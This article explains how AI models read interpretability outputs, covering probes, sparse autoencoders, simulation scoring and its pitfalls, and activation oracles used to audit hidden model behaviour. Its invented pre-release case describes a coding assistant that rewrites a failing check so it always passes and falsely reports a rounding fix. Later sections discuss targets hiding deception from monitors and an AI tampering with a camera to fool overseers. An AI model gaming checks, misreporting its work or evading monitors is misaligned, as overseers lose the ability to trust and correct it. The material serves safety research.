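# AI Models as Readers of Interpretability Outputs

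## Interpretability outputs and the models that read them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The networks studied are now mostly large language models, which turn text into numbers, transform those numbers many times and then predict what text comes next. Researchers build tools that convert the intermediate numbers into something easier to use, such as a score, a label or a paragraph of English. Until a few years ago, they built these tools mainly for people. Much of the output now goes first to another language model, which grades it, checks it for anything alarming or uses it to plan the next experiment. Often no person sees the original output.

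The target model is the model being examined. An interpretability output is anything a tool produces about the target's internals. A reader is a model that takes such an output, or the raw numbers from those internals, as input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses "reader" only for the tool that turns the numbers into text.

### What the tools produce

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for that token, and the list at a given layer is called an activation. In "they picnicked on the river bank", for example, the activation for "bank" has to encode that the word means the side of a river rather than a financial institution. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools for the Qwen family of models, covers Qwen3.5-27B,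 which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A single token therefore produces about 330,000 numbers, and a 500-token page about 160 million.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers gather activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses "probe" to mean "a freshly fitted linear decoder". Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect in real time when a model games the scoring of its task instead of doing the task.

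Probes take little compute to run, but each one detects only the property its makers trained it on. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) gave this limitation as their reason for trying a more flexible method in *Meta-Models*. They used a language model that takes another model's activations and a question, and returns an answer. Researchers now call such a model an activation oracle. An auditor might ask one whether the target model is following a hidden instruction, and get back a "yes" or a sentence of description.

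A sparse autoencoder needs no question to start from. It rests on two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out before describing their own. One is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The other is that it fits in more concepts than it has numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. The autoencoder tries to unpack them. Its encoder computes a strength for each of a very large set of learned directions, known as features, and its decoder adds the directions back together in those proportions:

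$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>* is its strength. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the remaining symbols are learned weights. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features, leaving the rest at zero.

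Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoders' reconstructions of the model's activations explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

A feature has no name until someone labels it. The bridge feature was identified only by its number, 31,164,353, until someone read the passages that activated it most and wrote a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) identifies this step as the main contrast with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation in ordinary English without a dictionary of features. An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text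 and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from that text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example from a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the explanation from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the rhyme with "rabbit". Such explanations also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions.

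### Why models do the reading

Researchers first turned to models to read interpretability outputs because there were too many for people to read. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on the grounds that inspection by hand "doesn't scale well". The results were poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did.

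Sparse autoencoders greatly increased the amount of material to interpret. Those released for Qwen3.5-27B have about 80,000 features for each of 64 layers, or about five million in total. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that shows a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature and prompts it for a label. A million features require 1.28 billion tokens of excerpts, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, roughly 30 working years to read. The paper puts the cost of labeling them with a model at $200.

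Labels are short, but an NLA writes several paragraphs about a single token at a single layer. If each explanation is 150 words, a 10,000-token transcript yields 1.5 million words. A person can read a sample, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, looking for recurring themes and discounting stray details. They also gave the tool to auditing agents, which are language models that run an investigation by themselves.

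More recently, the need for AI readers has come from changes in the target models. People could once learn a lot about a model's intentions from the reasoning it wrote out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. A company that monitors a model in use has to process activations as fast as the model produces them, so a person cannot do the first step.

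### The roles a reader can play

Readers do different jobs, and the differences matter because an output that serves one of them well may be useless to another.

| Role | What it receives | What it returns | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | An explanation and some fresh text | A prediction of where the feature will be active, or of what the target will decide | A scoring program, which compares the prediction with the truth and rates the explanation |
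| Reconstructor | A written explanation of one activation | A rebuilt activation | A training program, which rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt version is close |
| Judge | A text or report, and a written standard | A grade | Researchers comparing tools, or a program that discards whatever falls below a threshold |
| Monitor | A transcript, probe scores, explanations or raw activations from a model at work | A flag or a level of suspicion | A human reviewer, or a rule that blocks the action |
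| Investigator agent | Access to the target, a set of tools and a goal | A report on hidden behaviour, with evidence | An audit team, often after a judge has graded the report |

Simulators and reconstructors normally send their output to other programs, and a person sees at most an average score. The judge's role is closer to ordinary assessment. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

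One system often combines several roles. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) addresses the problem that someone with a question about a model seldom knows which of its thousands of features to look at. Its agents take a request in plain English, search for features that separate one group of prompts from another, and test explanations of those features. For each explanation, the agent writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, runs them through the target model, and revises the wording. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent's model, a revised explanation beat the first attempt for 83% of 60 features. The search also used a model as a judge, which screened the candidate features before a person would see them and kept between 0.2% and 4%.

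### From an activation to a verdict

In a hypothetical pre-release test, a company asks a coding assistant to repair a billing program that fails a check. The assistant edits the check so that it always passes, and reports that it has fixed a rounding error. As it makes the edit, one of its middle layers computes an activation of several thousand numbers.

A probe for reward hacking turns those numbers into a score of 0.93. The high score triggers a verbalizer, which takes the same activation and writes three paragraphs, one of them about getting the check to pass without repairing the function. A monitor receives the transcript, the score and the paragraphs, and flags the episode. The flag starts an investigator agent, which reruns the task with forty different wordings, requests explanations for each run, and writes an eight-page report concluding that the assistant tampers with checks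 when the prompt mentions a deadline. A judge grades the report eight out of ten against a written standard of evidence. The company's head of safety then reads the agent's one-page summary, sees the grade and delays the release.

Four language models read something before the head of safety read her one-page summary: the verbalizer, the monitor, the investigator agent and the judge. The probe, which is only a weighted sum, could count as a fifth reader. Only the probe and the verbalizer took in an activation. The monitor, the agent and the judge worked from scores and text, much of it written by other models. A reconstructor also had an influence months earlier, because the verbalizer learned to write from how well the reconstructor rebuilt activations. If the paragraph about the check was a confabulation, she cannot tell that from the summary.

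### Informed oversight

The idea that an overseer may be a model, and needs to see inside the system it oversees, predates most of these tools. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about it under the name informed oversight. He argued that someone who trains an AI system by rewarding good actions needs to know whatever the system knows about how good those actions are, or else they will reward actions that only look good. His example was an AI that makes original art. An overseer cannot tell from a painting whether the AI has plagiarised it. The overseer can check which pictures the AI looked up while it worked, but if the AI has memorised pictures in its weights, the overseer needs some technique for getting that information out of the network.

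Greater intelligence does not solve this by itself, as Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows with a Sudoku puzzle. A weak agent solves the whole puzzle but shows a stronger agent only part of its solution. The stronger agent must decide whether that part belongs to some complete solution. It can solve the puzzle too, but it will probably find a different solution, which doesn't tell it whether the part it was shown can be completed. One remedy is to let the stronger agent see the weaker one's thought processes. The stronger agent must then understand something about how the weaker one works internally, and interpretability tools are an attempt to provide that understanding.

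Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described an overseer consisting of a person with access to an earlier version of the model. The overseer repeatedly uses transparency tools to check the current version for deception throughout training. In a footnote, Hubinger allowed the model to replace the person some of the time. He also thought that a model that had already become deceptive might hide this even from an overseer more capable than itself.

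*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether an overseer gains from access to a model's internals. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the assistant had done. Because the observer runs in the same network as the assistant, it can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's behaviour. On tests for flattery, lying, cheating and similar behaviour, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two larger models with different weights, trained on the same data, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

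That gap probably overstates the benefit. An outside model that had none of this training and saw only the transcript scored 0.828, well above the two models that had the training, so those two are weak baselines. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer did only about as well as the outside transcript monitor. Activation oracles, which receive the target's activations, scored 0.796, below the outside model. Access to internals seems to help in some forms but not in others, and a competent model that reads only transcripts is a strong baseline.

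The head of safety in the invented case is therefore relying on three assumptions she has not checked. The first is that the reader uses the output. The monitor might have flagged the edit from the transcript alone, in which case the verbalizer's three paragraphs contributed nothing, however good they were. The second is that a person could check the output, given the time, and that its wording is not meaningful only to the model that received it. The third is that the reader cannot be misled by a fluent error, a blind spot shared by all the models in the chain, or a target that has learned to hide what it is doing. Confirming one assumption does not confirm the others, since a reader can make excellent use of text that no person could verify.

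## Explanations scored by how well a model predicts from them

One way to test whether an explanation is useful to a reader is to hide the thing it describes and see how well the reader can predict it from the explanation. Here the reader is a model, called the simulator, and the accuracy of its predictions is the explanation's score. This gives "a good explanation" an exact definition that doesn't depend on human judgment.

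### Simulating a neuron

The method goes back to OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They studied neurons, the individual units in a layer, each of which computes one number per token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers run the target model over 50,000 passages and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 sees these passages with the activation beside each token, and writes a short explanation.
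2. A second GPT-4 receives the explanation and some passages without activations. It predicts the activation at every token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*, and this is the score:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the text is "we don't stop, won't stop", with one token per word. The true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6. GPT-4's explanation is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The true activations average 2.8 and the predicted ones average 2. The numerator of the correlation is 52 and the denominator is about 69.7, so the score is about 0.75. Predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The score is below 1 only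 because the simulator missed the second "stop".

With a vaguer explanation, "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 and gets a higher score, 0.98, although the explanation is wrong about when the neuron stays silent. The researchers' choice of test text can reverse this ranking. If the text also includes "the bus will stop here", where the neuron is silent throughout, the vague explanation drops to 0.75 and the narrow one rises to 0.78.

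Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most. Explanations tend to score higher on this mixture. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random passages alone, though its features still scored higher than the alternatives. A blog post from the same year, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, shows how a mixed score can mislead. For many directions in activation space, the correlation was high across the whole mixture but close to zero within any one passage, because the simulator could predict which passages were active but not which words were responsible.

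The results for GPT-2 were weak even with this help. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. When the researchers searched for directions that would be easy to explain, instead of using individual neurons, the average in that layer rose to 0.718. Scores fell in deeper layers and fell sharply for larger target models. GPT-4 was also a worse simulator than people, so a low score could mean a bad explanation or a bad simulator. According to OpenAI, most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations were "not very interesting".

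Correlation also leaves out what a neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for this, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the target model runs:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{average change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

The change in output is a distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. The test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

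### Detection, fuzzing and intervention

The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues developed at the research group EleutherAI scores an explanation by how well it lets a model distinguish text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. They chose this test because a sparse autoencoder's feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of what there is to know about it is whether it is active at all.

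In detection scoring, the model reads the explanation and a handful of passages, then picks the passages that should activate the feature. In a 2024 account of the method, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated each feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 randomly chosen passages that did not. Fuzzing tests the explanation on individual words. Each passage has marks either on the tokens that activated the feature or on randomly chosen tokens, and the model says which passages are marked correctly. If a feature activated on both uses of "stop" in "we don't stop, won't stop", a correct version marks those two words, while a fuzzed version might mark "we" and "won't".

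| Score | What the model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600, or $18,700 one token at a time | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the active passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Picks out the correctly marked passages | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Turns explanation and passages into vectors and compares them | about $50 | 0.32 |

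The figures are from Paulo and colleagues. The costs are for scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, except for the embedding cost. Rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the explanations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

These tests only partly fix the problem with "stop". The passages where the feature is inactive come from random text, which rarely contains the word, so "the word 'stop'" still sorts the passages almost perfectly. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak check and suggested taking them from similar features. It also found that the scoring model failed badly at spotting the wrongly marked passages in fuzzing. When a model had to write new sentences from each explanation, for a significant fraction of explanations it wrote sentences that did not activate the feature.

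Paulo and colleagues also found features that no description of the input would fit. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words to do with reputation, and it is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, which could be almost anywhere. Its detection score is 0.6. Intervention scoring handles such cases by strengthening the feature while the target model writes, and measuring whether the resulting text makes the explanation easier to guess:

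$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *i* is text written with the feature strengthened, *g* is text written normally, *z* is the explanation, and *p* is the probability that a scoring model gives to the explanation after reading the text. Strengthening a feature enough makes any model repeat itself predictably, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the target model's output by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency toward higher intervention scores, so some features that look meaningless under fuzzing are easy to explain by intervention.

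Detection-style scoring is still the usual main measure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it to support the claim that a new type of network is easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for the new network and 60.5% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

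### From a good prediction to an informative explanation

All these scores assume that an explanation is informative if a model can predict the target well from it. This assumption can fail in several ways. The simulator may have already known the answers. The explanation may help by giving the answers away without describing the target. It may accurately describe something the target never learned. And an explanation that informs a model may not inform a person.

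Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between explanations that match the model's real decision process, those that look convincing, and those that help a user reach a goal. A prediction score measures how much an explanation helped one user with one goal, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation matches the model's inner workings.

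### Simulators that do not need the explanation

In automated simulatability, the simulator predicts a model's decisions instead of a neuron's activations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether explanations are responsible for the simulator's score. The study used text classifiers as targets, across six datasets. One classifier named a person's occupation from a short biography, and others sorted news stories by topic, film reviews by sentiment and short texts by emotion.

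Each trial used 40 texts, half of which the classifier had got right. Twenty were available as learning examples, and the simulator had to predict the classifier's answers on the other 20. Each setting had 50 trials. Some prompts gave the simulator only the task and the class names. Others added the learning examples with the classifier's answers, or one of three kinds of explanation: concepts extracted from the classifier's activations, weights showing which words mattered, or written reasons. No explanation covered the test texts. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, all open models.

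Simulators given only the class names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably a biography that misleads a classifier often misleads a language model in the same way.

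Explanations did little to improve the simulators' scores. For every simulator except Llama, average scores were between about 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt contained, and concept explanations typically added one to three points. Llama did worse with most kinds of explanation than with the examples alone. On one set of film reviews, the simulators agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, although they gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time when given just the class names. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Telling them to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

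One comparison involves two sets of explanations for the same classifier, which had to choose between dentist, physician and surgeon. A sparse autoencoder gave "dentist" a concept with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Singular value decomposition, an older method, gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist" and displayed no concept for "surgeon". Both sets scored 0.712 on average, so the scoring method isn't measuring much about the explanations.

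The gains from explanations were small but often statistically significant, and Poché and colleagues do not conclude that simulators ignore them. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so a more capable model might predict better from the same explanations.

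*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives some evidence against that hope. In the study, two Qwen models, the targets, explain their own odd behaviour or mistakes. A simulator model reads the transcript, with or without the explanation, and predicts what the target would do if the input were different. Ordinary explanations helped none of the five simulators, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the targets to explain themselves better. The new explanations improved the weak simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. An explanation's score can therefore depend on which model reads it.

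*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found much larger benefits. The target models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a model judge predicted the target's answer to an altered question, such as one about a sports car. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without help. The benefit also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. A simulator's raw score is therefore little evidence of an explanation's value unless the same simulator has also been scored on the same questions without the explanation.

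Detection and fuzzing are probably less exposed to this shortcut, because a language model can use prior knowledge to guess who is a dentist but has none about when feature 31,164,353 of a particular autoencoder is active.

### Explanations that give away the labels

One way to stop a simulator from doing the classifier's task itself is to hide the class names. Poché and colleagues tested a version in which "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" become Class_0, Class_1 and so on. The simulator has to work out what each label means from the learning material before it can predict anything.

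They then added a deliberately useless explanation, which names the predicted class as the concept behind the prediction. When the class names are visible, this means explaining the answer "surgeon" by "surgeon", and it scored only 0.002 above no explanation. With the names hidden, it beat every real method, scoring 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best of them, the sparse autoencoder.

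The useless explanation scored highest because it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the simulator can again classify the texts on its own. Hiding the class names in the explanations as well would not solve this, because synonyms also reveal them. For example, "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentist class about as well as the word "dentist" does. The sparse autoencoder came a close second, which suggests that much of its score may come from the same leak.

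Among other repairs, Poché and colleagues recommend testing simulators mainly on the target's mistakes. A simulator that matches all of a classifier's correct answers and 40% of its errors scores 0.7 when errors make up half of the test, but 0.52 when they make up four fifths. The lower score leaves more room for an explanation to raise it. This doesn't remove the mistakes that the simulator and target share, and the comparison with no explanation is still necessary.

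Another fix is to include the useless explanation in every test with hidden labels. A method that cannot beat it has not been shown to convey anything beyond the labels. The researchers also recommend using new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from memory, and reporting results separately for each of several simulators. Relying on one simulator is risky because Llama's results alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about explanations. But the other three gave the same answer about 85% of the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent simulators would be.

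### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

Even when a simulator relies on an explanation that leaks nothing, the score may not reflect anything the target learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. A random one has the same structure, but its weights are noise, so it can't write a sentence and has no learned concepts to find.

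They took the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. In some they replaced every weight with noise of matching size. In others they kept the trained embeddings, the list of numbers that initially represents each token, and randomised the rest. They also used the original models from before training. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations and score them by fuzzing.

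For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in one control, where the researchers kept the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score.

The control suggests how a random network can score so well. In a random network, the word "papers" still starts as the same list of numbers each time, and the same fixed weights transform it. The result is meaningless but recognisable, and an autoencoder can give it a feature. Heap and colleagues found one feature in an untrained model that responds to "papers" and another that responds to "trainers". A language model can easily write an explanation of such a feature and predict from it. The explanation is accurate, but it describes only the input text, not what the network does with it.

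They then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, to look for a difference that the scores had missed. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if features there represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still scored well. Averaging the scores over features hides this difference, because a feature for a single word can score as high as one for an abstract idea.

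Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation unless a random network scores lower on the same test. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had found that the scores could distinguish trained networks from random ones.

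*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness by keeping the target models trained and restricting what the autoencoders could learn. It fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or held its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest as usual. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. The restricted autoencoders could still learn something, so the result doesn't mean normal ones are worthless. But learning the directions, which are supposed to be the discovery, raised the score by only 0.03.

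Intervention scores seem more reliable in this respect. When Paulo and colleagues strengthened features from a trained autoencoder and from a randomly initialised one, the trained features scored clearly higher. The test used a trained target model, so it doesn't answer Heap and colleagues directly. But it measures a feature's effect on what the model writes, and a feature that only recognises the word "papers" may have no such effect.

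### How far model simulators agree with people

In November 2026, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley published *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the broadest comparison so far. They took five published studies in which people had used explanations for tasks such as improving a classifier, learning a rule or choosing a film, and replaced the people with 14 models. They tested only whether the models would rank the types of explanation in the same order as people had, and did not expect the scores themselves to match.

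Their reasoning is that a model can be wrong about every score and still get the order right, so long as its errors are similar. If *μ* is the average human score for an explanation and *ε* is the model's error on it, the order of two explanations is safe whenever

$$|\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2| < |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

One of the five studies taught people to judge blood alcohol levels. Those who saw "what if" explanations later got 63.6% right, those who saw causal explanations got 61.4%, and those who saw neither got 59.0%. If a model scored 20 points above the human average with "what if" explanations and 23 points above it with causal ones, its scores would be 83.6% and 84.4%. Causal explanations would then rank higher, because the model's errors differ by 3 points and the human averages differ by only 2.2. The comparison is least reliable when two explanations are close in quality, which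 is when a researcher is most likely to want help.

The models tended to agree with the human order, OpenAI's and Qwen's more than the rest. GPT-5's ratings of six ways to explain a film recommendation correlated at 0.90 with people's. The hardest case was a study in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models leaned towards the human order, but the agreement was clearly above zero for only five. With only three types of explanation to rank, a random guess matches the human order one time in six. Kenny and colleagues also treated the human order as fixed, so their margins of error don't include the chance that a new group of people would rank the explanations differently. They recommend using models to complement tests on people, not to replace them.

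Hong and Roth compared people and models on the same prediction task, using 50 questions with seven alterations each. Explanations made both the people and the model judges more accurate. This supports the basic assumption for short written reasons about everyday facts, which people find easy to read.

None of these studies asked people to read a description of a feature. The best evidence on that is the human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected for 81 explanations, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores. The two measures agree overall but still rank many individual explanations differently. People also had an easier task than the model, because they only rated how well an explanation fit a passage, from 1 to 4, while the model had to tell correct markings from incorrect ones. A person may think an explanation fits every passage they see and still be unable to predict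 where the feature will be active next. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that crowdsourced evaluations are also noisy and costly, and that they typically show people only the inputs that activate a feature most, where even "the word 'stop'" looks like a perfect explanation.

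## Models that answer questions about another model's activations

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to across many texts, but an auditor often has a question about a single text, such as whether the target model took a conversation for a test. Activation oracles, which take a target's activations and a question as input, are meant to answer questions like this.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

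A language model's layers process only lists of numbers, so researchers can put a meaningless placeholder token in a prompt and, partway through the computation, insert an activation from another model, the target, at that position. Patchscopes, an early method, did this with a copy of the target that had no additional training. The copy had never processed such an input, and the method needed careful tuning.

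*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. The researchers put an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, before an ordinary user message and ran the target on the combined prompt. GPT wrote questions and answers about the instruction, for example about the assistant's tone. The researchers then inserted the target's activations into the copy and trained it to give GPT's answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits this training with solving the problem of unfamiliar input, but lists the learned skill's generalization to new cases as a limitation.

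Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a much wider range of questions. They built oracles for three open models and, by a slightly different procedure, for Claude Haiku 3.5. For the open models, the oracle is a copy of the target plus a small set of extra weights, and training changes only the extra weights. To ask about three activations from layer 18, the researchers write a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the first three question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

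$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the oracle's own activation at placeholder *i*, *v<sub>i</sub>* is the target's activation, and the double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the oracle's is (3, 4), with length 5, and the target's is (0, 40), the program shrinks the target's to (0, 5) and adds the two to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its strength. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the oracle's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the numbers at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

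The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens come just before or after this? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A language model that had seen the instructions |

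Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many training examples as they like. It also seems to improve the oracle at other tasks. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction beat one without it on most tests. Training on the full million examples improved results further. That training took about 10 hours on one graphics processor for an oracle with eight billion parameters.

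### Four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on target models fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles' training had included activations only from the original models.

In the Taboo task, each of 20 target models, all copies of Gemma-2-9B, gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers told each target to reveal the word, collected its activations, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. Each target in a second set had learned to assume that the user was a particular gender, male or female, and to deny knowing it. The oracle identified the assumed gender about 97% of the time.

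The third task used Llama-3.3-70B models that follow an extra instruction hidden in a simple code. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that uses internals. This was the only one of the four tasks where a method that uses no internals scored higher than the oracle. That method starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and has the target complete it.

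For the fourth task, the researchers trained target models to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the altered and original models' activations on a request for a joke. An investigator agent then used ten of the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis about the training. The average score was 2 out of 5, the same as for a specialised tool. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic of the training but not that anything was wrong with it. The agent probably could not have scored higher, because five of the six targets hardly misbehaved outside their topic.

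These results are good for a tool that had no training on altered models. But for each secret-keeping task, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and chose the better one using a separate set of prompts with known answers. On Taboo, activations from one well-chosen token worked noticeably better than those from the whole prompt. An auditor who does not know the secret cannot choose questions and tokens this way.

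### Why training on known answers is not enough

A person could find every answer in the training set without looking at any activations. Four years before activation oracles appeared, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained why this is a problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally.

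The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a model that draws on the predictor's internals to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People can supply training answers only for cases simple enough for them to understand. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. In simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

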